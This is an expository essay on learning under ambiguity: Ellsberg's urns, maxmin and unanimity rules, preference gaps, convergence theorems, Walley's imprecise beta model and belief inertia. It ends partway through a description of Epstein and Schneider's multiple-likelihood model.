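# When ambiguity survives learning: signals of uncertain quality and preference gaps that more data cannot close

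## What is ambiguity, and when does it leave an agent without a preference?

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which an agent has a set of probabilities for an event rather than a single one. Economists contrast it with risk, where the agent knows the probabilities or takes them as known, as at a roulette table. Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be expressed in numbers; Keynes's later examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. An agent facing ambiguity may have no preference between two options, because some of its probabilities favour one and some favour the other. More data will often give it a preference, but in some environments no amount of data will, and much of the theory of learning under ambiguity is about identifying those environments.

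In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe a couple, John and Lisa, both 70 and both smokers, who look up their risk of heart disease on five medical websites. John's chance of developing it within ten years ranges from 25% to 53% across the sites, and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. The estimates differ because the researchers behind the calculators chose different predictors, databases and estimation methods, and each choice was defensible. John could average the five numbers, but he has no good way to decide how much weight each deserves.

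### Ellsberg's urns

The classical theory of choice does not allow for John's predicament. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of plausible axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. The agent's choices reveal these probabilities even if nobody has supplied any. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people break those axioms and do not want to obey them.

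The best-known example of ambiguity uses two urns. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives this version. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject knows nothing more about the mix. An experimenter draws one ball from each urn. The subject ranks four bets, each paying 100 dollars if it wins: black from A, red from A, black from B, and red from B. People commonly rank the two bets on A as equal, the two bets on B as equal, and either bet on A above either bet on B.

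Suppose the subject assigned a single probability *p* to drawing black from urn B. Preferring black from A to black from B requires *p* < ½, and preferring red from A to red from B requires 1 − *p* < ½, which means *p* > ½, so no value of *p* satisfies both. Attitudes to risk cannot reconcile these preferences with a single probability either, since all four bets have the same two possible outcomes.

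A variant with one urn shows which axiom is violated. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or green in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on red or green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on yellow or green | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, and would rather bet on yellow-or-green than on red-or-green. The lower two rows are the upper two with a prize added in the green column. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, that addition should not change the ranking, because both bets receive it. But most people do change their ranking, and in each pair they pick the bet whose chances they know.

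One objection is that the subject has no reason to think urn B leans towards either colour, so symmetry alone should make the probability of black ½. A subject who still feels uneasy can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and will then win with probability ½ whatever the urn holds. Gilboa and Marinacci accept the appeal to symmetry for urns but deny that it generalises. "The planet warms by at least four degrees" and "it does not" are not symmetric possibilities, so symmetry gives no reason to assign each a probability of ½. Someone who did so for four degrees could do the same for five, and would then have to hold that warming of between four and five degrees has no chance at all. In most practical problems, people know too much to treat the possibilities alike and too little to settle on one distribution. That seems right, and it means the urn examples understate the difficulty.

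### Two rules for a set of priors

One natural response is to let the agent hold a set of priors, meaning all the probability distributions it considers admissible before seeing data. For urn B, the set might contain every probability of black from 0 to 1, or only those from 0.4 to 0.6 if the agent thinks a lopsided mix is far-fetched. The agent then needs a rule for choosing based on this set, and two such rules dominate the literature.

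Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper a journal published in 1989, gave the axioms for the maxmin rule. The agent computes the expected utility of an option under every admissible probability, keeps the lowest figure, and ranks options by it. Writing *C* for the set of priors and *u* for utility, the value of an option *f* is

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

With a prize of utility 1 and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for urn B, each bet on A is worth 0.5. Each bet on B is worth 0.4, because the worst admissible mix has 40 black balls for the bet on black and 40 red balls for the bet on red. Both bets on A therefore rank above both bets on B, which is the usual ranking. In Ellsberg's own, milder account, people act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

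The unanimity rule comes from Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a working paper of 1986 that reached print in 2002. The agent prefers *f* to *g* only if every admissible probability ranks it higher:

$$f \succ g \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)] \ \text{ for every } P \in C$$

If one option is better under some of the agent's probabilities and worse under others, the agent has no preference between them. This rule does not reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. A bet on black from A wins with probability 0.5 and a bet on black from B with anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so neither bet is better under every probability and the rule does not determine a choice. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for an option it prefers.

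The classical theory assumes that preferences are complete, so an agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. It also assumes independence, which means that mixing both options with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. Bewley kept independence and dropped completeness, while Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness and weakened independence. The coin toss from the symmetry argument shows why they had to weaken it. A maxmin agent values a bet on black from B and a bet on red from B at 0.4 each. Suppose each bet is mixed, half and half, with a bet on red from B. The black-red mixture wins with probability ½ whatever the urn holds, so its value is 0.5. The red bet is unchanged by the mixing and stays at 0.4. The agent was indifferent between the original bets but prefers the black-red mixture because it hedges against the unknown composition.

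An agent could use both unanimity and maxmin with the same set of priors. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a model, which they built with Fabio Maccheroni and David Schmeidler in 2010, that has an incomplete preference relation following unanimity and a complete one following maxmin. On this view, an agent might use maxmin when it has to choose between options that its considered preferences don't rank.

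### How wide is a gap?

An agent has a preference gap between two options when it prefers neither and slightly improving one does not create a preference. The second condition distinguishes a gap from indifference and makes gaps measurable.

Take a contract that pays 1 if John develops heart disease within ten years and nothing otherwise, and count payoffs in units of utility so that risk attitudes drop out. Under a probability *p* the contract has expected utility *p*. A sure payment of *c* is worth *c* under every probability. Let the admissible probabilities run from *p*-low to *p*-high. Under unanimity John prefers the contract when *c* is below *p*-low, since every probability then puts the contract ahead, and he prefers the payment when *c* is above *p*-high. For every sure amount strictly between the two, some probabilities favour the contract and others the payment, and he has no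 preference. So the width of the gap is the width of the interval:

$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}$$

For John that is 0.53 − 0.25 = 0.28. For the same contract on Lisa it is 0.16. Offer John 0.40 and he has no preference; raise the offer to 0.41 and he still has none. A John who was sure that the probability was 0.40 would have been indifferent at first and would have taken the extra hundredth at once. (What happens exactly at the endpoints depends on whether one writes the rule with strict inequalities, as Bewley did, or with weak ones. Nothing below turns on it.)

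When both options are uncertain, the relevant interval is the range of the difference between their expected utilities. If the probability *p* of drawing black from B is between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference between betting on black and betting on red is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Either bet would need a bonus of more than 0.2 before the agent preferred it. Ambiguity about events does not always produce a gap, though. The agent prefers a contract that pays if John falls ill within ten years to one that pays if he falls ill within five, even though both events are ambiguous. The ten-year contract has the higher expected utility under every admissible probability, provided each one gives some chance to the later years.

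The maxmin rule closes every preference gap because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. John now values his contract at 0.25 and would take 0.26 instead. The interval still makes his valuations cautious. A contract that pays if John stays healthy is worth 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 to him, so the separate values of the two contracts add up to 0.72, though exactly one of them is certain to pay. The shortfall from 1 is 0.28, the width of the old gap. The lowest admissible probabilities of events form a capacity, a measure of belief that, unlike a probability, need not be additive.

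Inaction alone does not reveal whether an agent follows maxmin or Bewley's rule of unanimity with inertia. Gilboa and Marinacci give a market example, after James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, in which an asset pays 1 in one state and −1 in the other, and the probability of the good state lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin trader values both owning the asset and owing it to someone else at −0.2, so at any price between −0.2 and 0.2 the trader neither buys nor sells. A Bewley trader with no position does not trade in that range either. The two rules can differ when the agent already owns the asset. If John is given his contract and then offered a price for it, under maxmin he sells for anything above 0.25. Under Bewley's rule he sells only above 0.53, where selling is better under every probability he considers.

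Experimenters have looked for this kind of difference in people. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choice tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit Bewley's model and contradict models that assume complete preferences. They report evidence for preference gaps that come from multiple priors.

Under maxmin, a set of priors inferred from an agent's choices reflects both the agent's information and its attitude toward ambiguity. A small set may mean that the agent knows a lot, or that ignorance does not bother it much. So if the set shrinks over time, the agent may not have learned anything.

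### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

John's gap is belief-based, because one option is better under some of his probabilities and worse under others. Bewley's model allows only this kind of gap, since it assumes that the agent can always rank options whose outcomes are certain.

Someone choosing between a job with a higher salary and a job with longer holidays may have no preference even if she knows the exact terms of both. On one way of weighing money against time, the higher-paid job is worth 0.7 and the other 0.5. On another, which she finds equally acceptable, the values are reversed. A slightly larger salary would not give her a preference. This gap is taste-based because her utility functions rank the jobs differently, and would do so whatever the probabilities were.

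*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) formalizes this distinction as "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". It models indecisiveness in tastes with one probability distribution and several utility functions, the reverse of Bewley's model. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives axioms for agents with both kinds of indecisiveness, represented by a set of probabilities and a set of utilities. Such an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every admissible combination of probability and utility.

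Evidence can close a preference gap only if the gap comes from the agent's beliefs. The job-seeker could study both contracts for a year and still have no preference, because she isn't missing any facts about the jobs. Experience might change her tastes, but that is different from learning what is true. When a gap comes partly from beliefs, evidence can remove only that part. If the salaried job is with a firm that might fail, she can learn the exact odds of failure and still find that her two weighings conflict. Whether gaps last matters to designers of AI agents because one proposal for keeping an agent shutdownable relies on its having no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. If that gap comes from the agent's beliefs, it may close as the agent learns.

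### What evidence does to a set of priors

Bayes' rule governs how a single probability responds to a signal. It requires a likelihood for each hypothesis about the world, meaning the probability of each possible signal given that hypothesis. For a hypothesis *h* and a signal *s*,

$$P(h \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(s)}$$

With two rival hypotheses it is easier to work in odds: the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

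An agent watches an experimenter draw balls from urn B and return each one. The agent is sure that either 60 or 40 of the urn's 100 balls are black, and its admissible probabilities for "60" run from 0.2 to 0.8. Its probability that the next ball is black therefore runs from 0.44 to 0.56, a gap of 0.12. Every black ball multiplies the odds on "60" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every red ball divides them by 1.5. After 100 draws, 60 of them black, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300. Prior odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 have become roughly 830 to 1 and 13,300 to 1. These still differ, but both are close to certainty, and the gap for the next ball has fallen to about 0.0002.

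That calculation used full Bayesian updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to each admissible prior and keeps all the results. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived this method from axioms about choice. The main alternative is maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised in 1993. The agent keeps only the priors under which what it has just seen was most probable, and applies Bayes' rule to those.

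The rules can diverge after a single draw. If the first ball is black, full Bayesian updating gives a probability of black on the next draw that runs from about 0.45 to 0.57, hardly narrower than before. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the prior that made a black ball most likely, the one that put 0.8 on "60", so the gap closes and the agent holds a single probability of about 0.57. If the first ball had been red, the rule would have kept the prior at the other end, and the probability of black would have been about 0.43.

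Gilboa and Marinacci compare the priors to a panel of experts. With full Bayesian updating, the agent updates each expert's view but keeps the whole panel, even an expert the data have nearly refuted. With maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the experts who best predicted the data. Gilboa and Marinacci consider both rules extreme, and the urn example supports this view, though how either rule behaves over a long run of data is a separate question.

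Neither rule lets the agent tell apart two hypotheses that imply the same data-generating process, which is the probability law that produces the observations. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Suppose a third urn, C, also holds either 60 black balls or 40, and the agent has to bet on a ball from C but will only ever see draws from B. One hypothesis is that B and C both hold 60 black balls, and another is that B holds 60 and C holds 40. Both imply that draws from B come up black 60% of the time, so the ratio of their likelihoods is 1 for every possible sequence of draws, and the odds between them never change.

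The identified set is the set of hypotheses that remain compatible with the data, however much of it there is. Partial identification means that this set has more than one member, as it does here. If the agent's probabilities for "C holds 60" run from 0.2 to 0.8 whatever B holds, its gap for a bet on black from C stays at 0.12 even after a million draws from B. Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't narrow the gap either, because priors that differ only about urn C give the draws from B the same probability, so they all tie for best and the agent keeps them all.

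## When does unlimited data remove ambiguity?

After 100 draws from urn B, the agent had almost closed its gap for the next ball. Massimo Marinacci proved in *Learning from Ambiguous Urns* (2002) that this result does not depend on the numbers chosen. In his setting, an agent has a set of priors about an urn's composition and draws from the urn repeatedly, with replacement. Each composition has a single likelihood, so the probability of a black ball if the urn holds 60 of them is the same under every prior. The priors differ only in how probable they make each composition.

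The theorem's main condition is that every prior gives the true composition a positive probability. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) restates the result that, under this condition, all the posteriors (the probabilities after updating) concentrate on the truth. Marinacci measured ambiguity by the difference between an option's expected utility under the most favourable prior and under the least favourable. For a bet against a sure payment, that difference is the width of the preference gap, and it shrinks to zero.

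### Why the priors come to agree

Updating multiplies each prior's odds on a rival composition, against the true one, by the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true composition's. This ratio is the same for every prior, because each composition has only one likelihood, so the priors differ only in their starting odds. By the law of large numbers, the ratio shrinks towards zero exponentially as draws accumulate. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the rival predicts data that the true composition generates. The odds on the rival therefore also approach zero, from any finite starting odds.

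If urn B holds 60 black balls and the only rival hypothesis is that it holds 40, each draw multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 1.08 on average. A prior that gave the truth one chance in a million needs about 170 draws to reach even odds, and one that gave it one chance in a trillion needs about 340. Any prior that gives the truth a nonzero chance eventually reaches even odds, but the smaller that chance, the more draws it needs.

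With infinitely many priors, there may be no number of draws after which they all nearly agree. Suppose the set contains every prior that gives "60" a positive probability, however small. After a million draws, a prior that started close enough to zero still gives "60" almost no chance, so the agent's probability for a black ball still ranges over everything between 0.4 and 0.6. Marinacci and Massari exclude this case by requiring the set of priors to be compact, which for a finite list of hypotheses means that no prior gives any hypothesis less than some fixed minimum weight. In one of their examples, every prior gives each composition at least a one-in-ten chance.

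### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same data. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it for two probability laws *P* and *Q* over infinite sequences of observations. Suppose that every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. Then, with probability 1 under *Q*, the largest difference between the two laws' forecasts, taken over all events in the entire future, goes to zero as observations accumulate. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the condition as requiring the two people to agree on which events are possible. A person certain that urn B holds 60 black balls and a person certain that it holds 40 do not meet this condition, and no sequence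 of draws will make their forecasts converge.

The theorem also applies to an agent with several priors if we treat each prior as a separate person. Because it covers two priors at a time, it extends to any finite set of priors, but it doesn't guarantee a single time by which all the priors in an infinite set will nearly agree.

Its condition is also stricter than a bet on the next ball requires. For example, an urn may be so large that the fraction of black balls could be any number from 0 to 1. An agent whose prior spreads probability evenly over that range gives probability zero to a fraction of exactly 0.6. If 0.6 is the truth, the agent will always give that exact value probability zero, yet its probability that the next ball is black will converge to 0.6. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, studied weaker kinds of merging that concern only the near future,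 and the gaps in Marinacci and Massari's work are of this near-term kind. Data can therefore close a gap for a bet on the next draw without closing one for a bet on the infinite run, which nobody could ever settle.

### How fast the gap closes

Neither theorem specifies how much data is enough. In 1996, the statistician Peter Walley proposed a model that gives an exact answer. His standard problem was to predict the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown at the start. The person drawing may not know which colours are possible, and Walley wanted a prediction that would not depend on how that person listed them.

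With two outcomes, his model becomes the imprecise beta model. A beta prior works like a memory of imaginary draws. If its strength is *s* and its mean is *t*, the agent reasons as if it had already seen *s* draws, a fraction *t* of them black. After *k* black balls in *n* real draws, the probability that the next one is black is (*k* + *st*)/(*n* + *s*). Walley fixed *s* and let *t* take every value between 0 and 1. At one extreme all the imaginary draws were red, at the other all were black, and the probability runs between

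$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

The width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), whatever colours come up. In the table, *s* = 2, 60% of the draws are black, and the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 on black and a sure 0.55.

| Draws | Range for black | Width of the gap | Bet on black or a sure 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | no preference |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.17 | no preference |
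| 100 | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0.02 | prefers the bet |
| 1,000 | 0.599 to 0.601 | 0.002 | prefers the bet |

At the start, the agent has no preference between the bet and any sure amount strictly between 0 and 1. After a thousand draws, it has no preference only when the sure amount is within about a thousandth of 0.6.

When choosing between a bet on black and a bet on red, the agent prefers black once the black balls drawn outnumber the red by more than *s*, which here means by at least three. If the urn is exactly half black, the lead will keep returning to zero and the agent will keep losing its preference. But the bonus needed to make it prefer one bet gets smaller with every draw, so any fixed bonus will eventually be enough.

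Chel Hee Lee, who wrote software for the model, reproduces one of Walley's cases. One of the six marbles drawn is red, *s* is 2, and the probability of red on the next draw runs from 0.125 to 0.375. This interval is the same whether the colours are listed as "red" and "not red" or as four separate colours. An agent with a single uniform prior would give 0.25 with the first list and 0.2 with the second.

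### Belief inertia

The analyst has to choose *s*. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes 99 draws if *s* is 1, 198 if it is 2, and 99,000 if it is 1,000. If the set contains priors of every strength, no number of draws is enough, which philosophers call belief inertia. Walley noted in 1991 that some kinds of imprecise probability have trouble with learning from experience, and the philosopher James Joyce gave the example that most later discussion uses.

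In Joyce's example, an agent has no evidence about a coin's bias. Joyce holds that beliefs should go no further than the evidence, so the agent's set of priors must include every distribution over the possible biases. The agent's probability for heads then ranges from 0 to 1. After a thousand flips, 500 of them heads, the range is the same, because for any value strictly between 0 and 1, some prior in the set gives heads that probability even after the flips. Under the unanimity rule, the agent still has no preference between a bet on heads and a sure payment of 0.01. Joyce accepts this result and writes, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." On his view, learning requires some prior opinion about how data should change one's beliefs, and an agent this ignorant has none.

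Joyce also outlined a solution for people who are less strict about evidence than he is. They could exclude priors that rule out whole ranges of biases or that start out nearly certain of heads or of tails. Vallinder proved in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that these exclusions are not enough. Suppose every prior must put the initial probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. The set still contains a beta prior with a mean of 0.79 and the strength of 6,250 imaginary flips, which puts heads at 0.75 after the thousand real flips. After a million flips, half of them heads, a prior a thousand times stronger gives the same result. However many flips are observed, the set still contains priors strong enough to stay almost where they started, so its range of probabilities does not narrow.

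Vallinder suggests that learning would become possible if the set contained only beta priors whose two parameters stay within a fixed ratio of each other. This seems to be a mistake, because the ratio determines a prior's mean but not its strength. If the permitted ratio is four to one, the 6,250-flip prior meets the condition and Vallinder's own theorem applies. Limiting the sum of the parameters, which is Walley's *s*, does restore learning.

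Vallinder argues that Joyce cannot confine inertia to odd cases like a coin of unknown bias. Before any evidence arrives, the strict view admits nearly every probability function. It may require the agent to match its beliefs to known chances, but that fixes only the probability of rain *given* that the chance of rain is 0.3, not how likely a chance of 0.3 is. Physical symmetry helps little, because to infer that a balanced coin has an even chance of heads, the agent must already believe that the time of day and the size of the coin make no difference, and its beliefs about those matters are just as imprecise. The agent ends up with the widest possible range of probabilities for every proposition that its evidence neither entails nor refutes.

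Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- Discard any prior that gave too low a probability to what the agent then observed. Vallinder objects that the order in which evidence arrives can then affect the result, and that the agent may end up with no priors left.
- Keep all the priors but attach a weight to each, and let the weights respond to data. Richard Bradley's version ranks judgements by confidence, so that after 500 heads in 1,000 flips the agent is more confident in "between 0.48 and 0.52" than in "above 0.6". This closes a preference gap only if the agent's rule for choosing also ignores judgements in which it has little confidence.
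- Use a different theory of updating. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* examines Henry Kyburg's system, in which Bayesian conditioning is only a special case, and finds that it avoids inertia in a broad range of circumstances.
- Let agents choose their set of priors more freely, so that it need not contain everything the evidence allows.

Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Vallinder objects that most repairs let the agent go beyond its evidence, which was Joyce's complaint against single probabilities. This objection is serious for Joyce, but much weaker against someone who adopted a set of priors for other reasons and is willing to set *s* at 2.

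Inertia can also keep a preference gap open in an environment that is ideal for learning. The coin's flips are independent, its bias never changes, and beliefs updated from any single prior that gives every range of biases some probability would converge to the true bias. The gap stays open because of how the agent's set of priors was built.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Marinacci's theorem requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. Marinacci and Massari dropped that requirement and found that ambiguity can fade even when the agent never learns the truth.

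Their agent believes an urn holds three balls, two of them the same colour, so the fraction of white balls is either 1/3 or 2/3. It has two priors, which give "2/3" probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4. The probability that the next ball is white is therefore 0.5 under the first prior and about 0.583 under the second, a gap of about 0.083. Each white ball drawn doubles the odds on "2/3", and each red ball halves them.

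Suppose the true fraction is 3/5, which the agent has not considered. After 100 draws, 60 of them white, the odds on "2/3" have grown by a factor of about a million under both priors. The gap has closed, but the agent is now almost certain of something false. It would turn down a sure 0.65 for a bet worth 0.6. The same happens if someone secretly arranges for the balls to come out white, white, red, repeatedly. The agent never notices the pattern, and under both priors it becomes almost certain of "2/3" because that fits the data better than "1/3".

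In general, if one hypothesis eventually outpredicts all its rivals on the data that occur, every prior that gave it enough weight will converge on it, even if it is false. If several hypotheses tie for best, ambiguity still fades as long as they make the same predictions. Marinacci and Massari prove that tied hypotheses must make the same predictions if every outcome has a positive probability of occurring after every history.

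Two kinds of tie preserve ambiguity. In the first, rival hypotheses make different predictions, but the data keep returning to equal support for each. If the balls alternate white, red, white, red, the odds and the gap of 0.083 return to their starting values after every even number of draws. If the draws are random from an urn that is half white, the gap also returns infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The chance of having drawn exactly as many white balls as red is about 8% after 100 draws and 0.8% after 10,000. Most of the time one colour is well ahead, and both priors lead to a high probability for the same wrong hypothesis.

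In the second kind of tie, the hypotheses differ only about things that never happen. Marinacci and Massari describe an urn with three colours, *a*, *b* and *c*. Both hypotheses give *a* a probability of 1/2. The first gives *b* 3/8 and *c* 1/8, and the second reverses them. If every draw comes up *a*, the odds between the hypotheses never change. An agent with two priors, which put 0.3 and 0.7 on the first hypothesis, will therefore keep two probabilities for *b*, 0.2 and 0.3, however many draws it sees.

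Such exact ties are very unlikely if the agent has finitely many simple hypotheses and the truth is drawn at random, which suggests that ambiguity should usually fade. Marinacci and Massari caution against applying this conclusion to real problems, because real processes and people's models of them are not drawn at random. In the stock market, their example, researchers have proposed several models of returns and no statistical test clearly favours one, so an investor who takes them all seriously still faces ambiguity after decades of price data.

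The same qualification applies to AI agents. In the DeepMind paper *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to respond to ambiguity, using disagreement within an ensemble of learners in place of a set of priors. They write that learning "reduces ambiguity to risk", because with unlimited data the priors all converge to the best model available. This holds when there is a single best model, or when the best models agree about everything the agent's choices depend on.

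### Gaps that close like confidence intervals

The speed of learning in Walley's model does not hold for every set of priors. In *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* (1988), Bewley, whose unanimity rule defines the gaps, argued that classical statisticians unknowingly act like agents with a set of priors. They act on a hypothesis test only when the case for doing so is strong enough, and his agent leaves the status quo on much the same condition. In the published version, Bewley (2011) studied linear regression with normally distributed errors. For each degree of aversion to uncertainty, he constructed a set of priors centred on a uniform one and showed that the resulting set of posterior means has the same properties as a standard confidence region.

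A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. Halving the gap in the imprecise beta model takes only about twice the data. For a proportion near 0.6, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.19 wide after 100 draws and 0.06 after 1,000, while the imprecise beta gaps in the table above are 0.02 and 0.002. Both widths go to zero, but an agent of Bewley's kind would remain undecided over a much wider range of offers. The imprecise beta agent's gap of 0.02 after 100 draws means that its priors, once updated, give nearly the same average. Each may still leave the urn's composition uncertain by much more than 0.02.

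Both models assume a stable law that repeated observation can reveal. The usual way to express this is Bruno de Finetti's notion of exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable for an agent if their order makes no difference to it. The agent can then treat them as draws from an urn of unknown composition, and long-run frequencies reveal that composition. If every draw came from a different, unrelated urn, the agent would learn almost nothing about the next urn. De Finetti's theorem assumes complete preferences that fit expected utility. De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009) studied exchangeability without those assumptions, so the agent may have preference gaps. They based their analysis on a theorem about long-run averages that starts from preferences instead of probabilities.

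### The assumptions

For data to close a belief-based gap completely, all of these must hold:

- **A stable process.** The observations come from one fixed law, or from a changing one whose changes the agent's hypotheses describe well enough.
- **One likelihood for each hypothesis.** An agent that admits several likelihoods for the same signal can acquire ambiguity from data even if it had none before.
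- **A clear winner.** One hypothesis eventually predicts better than the rest, or the hypotheses that tie for best agree. The winner need not be true.
- **Relevant data.** The surviving hypotheses agree about the outcomes on which the agent's options depend, including outcomes that it has never observed.
- **Limited stubbornness.** No prior gives the winning hypothesis less than some minimum weight or, in the beta model, has more than some maximum strength.
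- **Bayesian updating of every prior.** Zimper and Ma, in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, built a model in which ambiguity can last even with a single urn. For agents whose beliefs form a capacity, *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (2011) found that several standard updating rules make ambiguity grow as data accumulate.

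## What happens when part of every signal cannot be learned?

Marinacci's agent always knows how to interpret a draw, because each hypothesis about the urn has a single likelihood. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) lets the agent consider several likelihoods for the same hypothesis. The agent can then learn only part of what determines each signal, and the agent's ambiguity about the rest remains even with unlimited data. Huber (1973) and Walley (1991) had already proposed models with multiple likelihoods, but neither connected them to an axiomatic theory of choice over time.

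### Three ways to fill an urn

Epstein and Schneider describe three scenarios, all with urns of five black or white balls. One of the five is the coin ball. Someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight and puts in a black ball for heads or a white one for tails. The scenarios differ in the other four balls.

- In the known urn, two of the other balls are black and two are white. The urn therefore holds either two or three black balls, with equal probability. The agent draws one ball each period and returns it.
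- In the fixed urn, the agent knows only that the other four include at least one ball of each colour. One, two or three of them may be black, and the agent has no probabilities for these cases. It again draws from the same urn every period.
- With the refilled urns, the coin ball keeps its colour throughout, but a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw. No administrator knows what was in the earlier urns or what came out of them. Each has a single instruction, to include at least one ball of each colour.

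Before the first draw, the fixed urn and the first refilled urn look alike, so the agent should be indifferent between betting on one and on the other. If it dislikes ambiguity, it will show Ellsberg's pattern, preferring a bet on the known urn to a bet on either of them, whichever colour it bets on.

Suppose the agent now sees the same sequence of colours in all three scenarios. Its preference for the known urn over the fixed urn should fade, since a long enough sample reveals what the fixed urn holds. Its preference for the known urn over the refilled urns should last, because one administrator's choices don't help predict the next one's. The agent should also come to prefer the fixed urn to the refilled urns. After seeing one black ball from each, it should already prefer to bet on a second black ball from the fixed urn. An agent with a single probability for every event cannot make these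 choices, because it never shows Ellsberg's pattern.

The model that Epstein and Schneider built produces all of these choices. For an agent that takes every permitted filling seriously, it gives these probabilities that the next ball is black:

| | Known urn | Fixed urn | Refilled urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| After one black ball | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
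| After very many draws, 60% of them black | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The middle row shows why the fixed and refilled urns differ after a single draw. For someone betting on black, the worst case with the fixed urn is that only one of the four other balls is black. But then the black ball just drawn is good evidence that the coin ball is black, raising that probability to 2/3. The chance of drawing another black ball is therefore (2/3 + 1)/5, or 0.33. With the refilled urns, the worst case can combine two different fillings. The last urn may have held three black balls among the other four, so drawing a black one revealed little and the coin ball is black with probability only 4/7. The next urn may have only one black ball among the other four. The chance of black is then (4/7 + 1)/5, or 0.31.

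### The parts of the model

The model starts with a parameter space, a list of hypotheses about whatever stays the same from one signal to the next. For the refilled urns, the hypotheses are "the coin ball is black" and "the coin ball is white". A set of priors over these hypotheses represents the agent's initial beliefs. Here the set needs only one prior, which gives each colour probability ½, because the agent knows the coin was fair.

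A set of likelihoods represents everything else that affects the signals. If the coin ball is black, the chance of drawing black is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on whether one, two or three of the other balls are black. If the coin ball is white, the chance is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The agent may also allow likelihoods between these values. The set stays the same in every period and after every history, because the agent thinks the same kind of process produces each signal. But any likelihood in the set may apply to any given draw.

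For the fixed urn, the model puts the ambiguity in the agent's priors instead. The hypotheses are the possible total numbers of black balls, each with one likelihood, and the agent has several priors over them. This is Marinacci's case, and the ambiguity fades as the agent learns.

To learn from data, the agent considers theories of how the sample came about. A theory consists of a prior and a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past signal. For the refilled urns, the likelihoods describe how each administrator filled the urn. With three possible fillings for each draw, ten draws allow 59,049 sequences of fillings.

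The agent then applies a likelihood-ratio test. It calculates how probable each theory made the observed sample and discards any theory that does too badly compared with the best one. With $\mu_0$ for the prior, $\ell_j$ for the likelihood applied to the *j*-th signal $s_j$, and θ for a hypothesis, a theory survives if

$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\max_{\tilde\mu_0,\,\tilde\ell}\int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\tilde\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\,d\tilde\mu_0(\theta)$$

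The threshold α is above 0 and at most 1. The agent applies Bayes' rule to each surviving theory and keeps all the resulting posteriors. At α = 1, only the best-fitting theories survive, which is maximum-likelihood updating. As α approaches 0, every theory survives, which is full Bayesian updating. The agent repeats the test on all theories after each new signal, so it can readmit a theory it discarded earlier.

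Finally, the agent forms its one-step-ahead beliefs, the set of probabilities for the next signal. It combines every surviving posterior $\mu_t$ with every likelihood in the original set $\mathcal L$:

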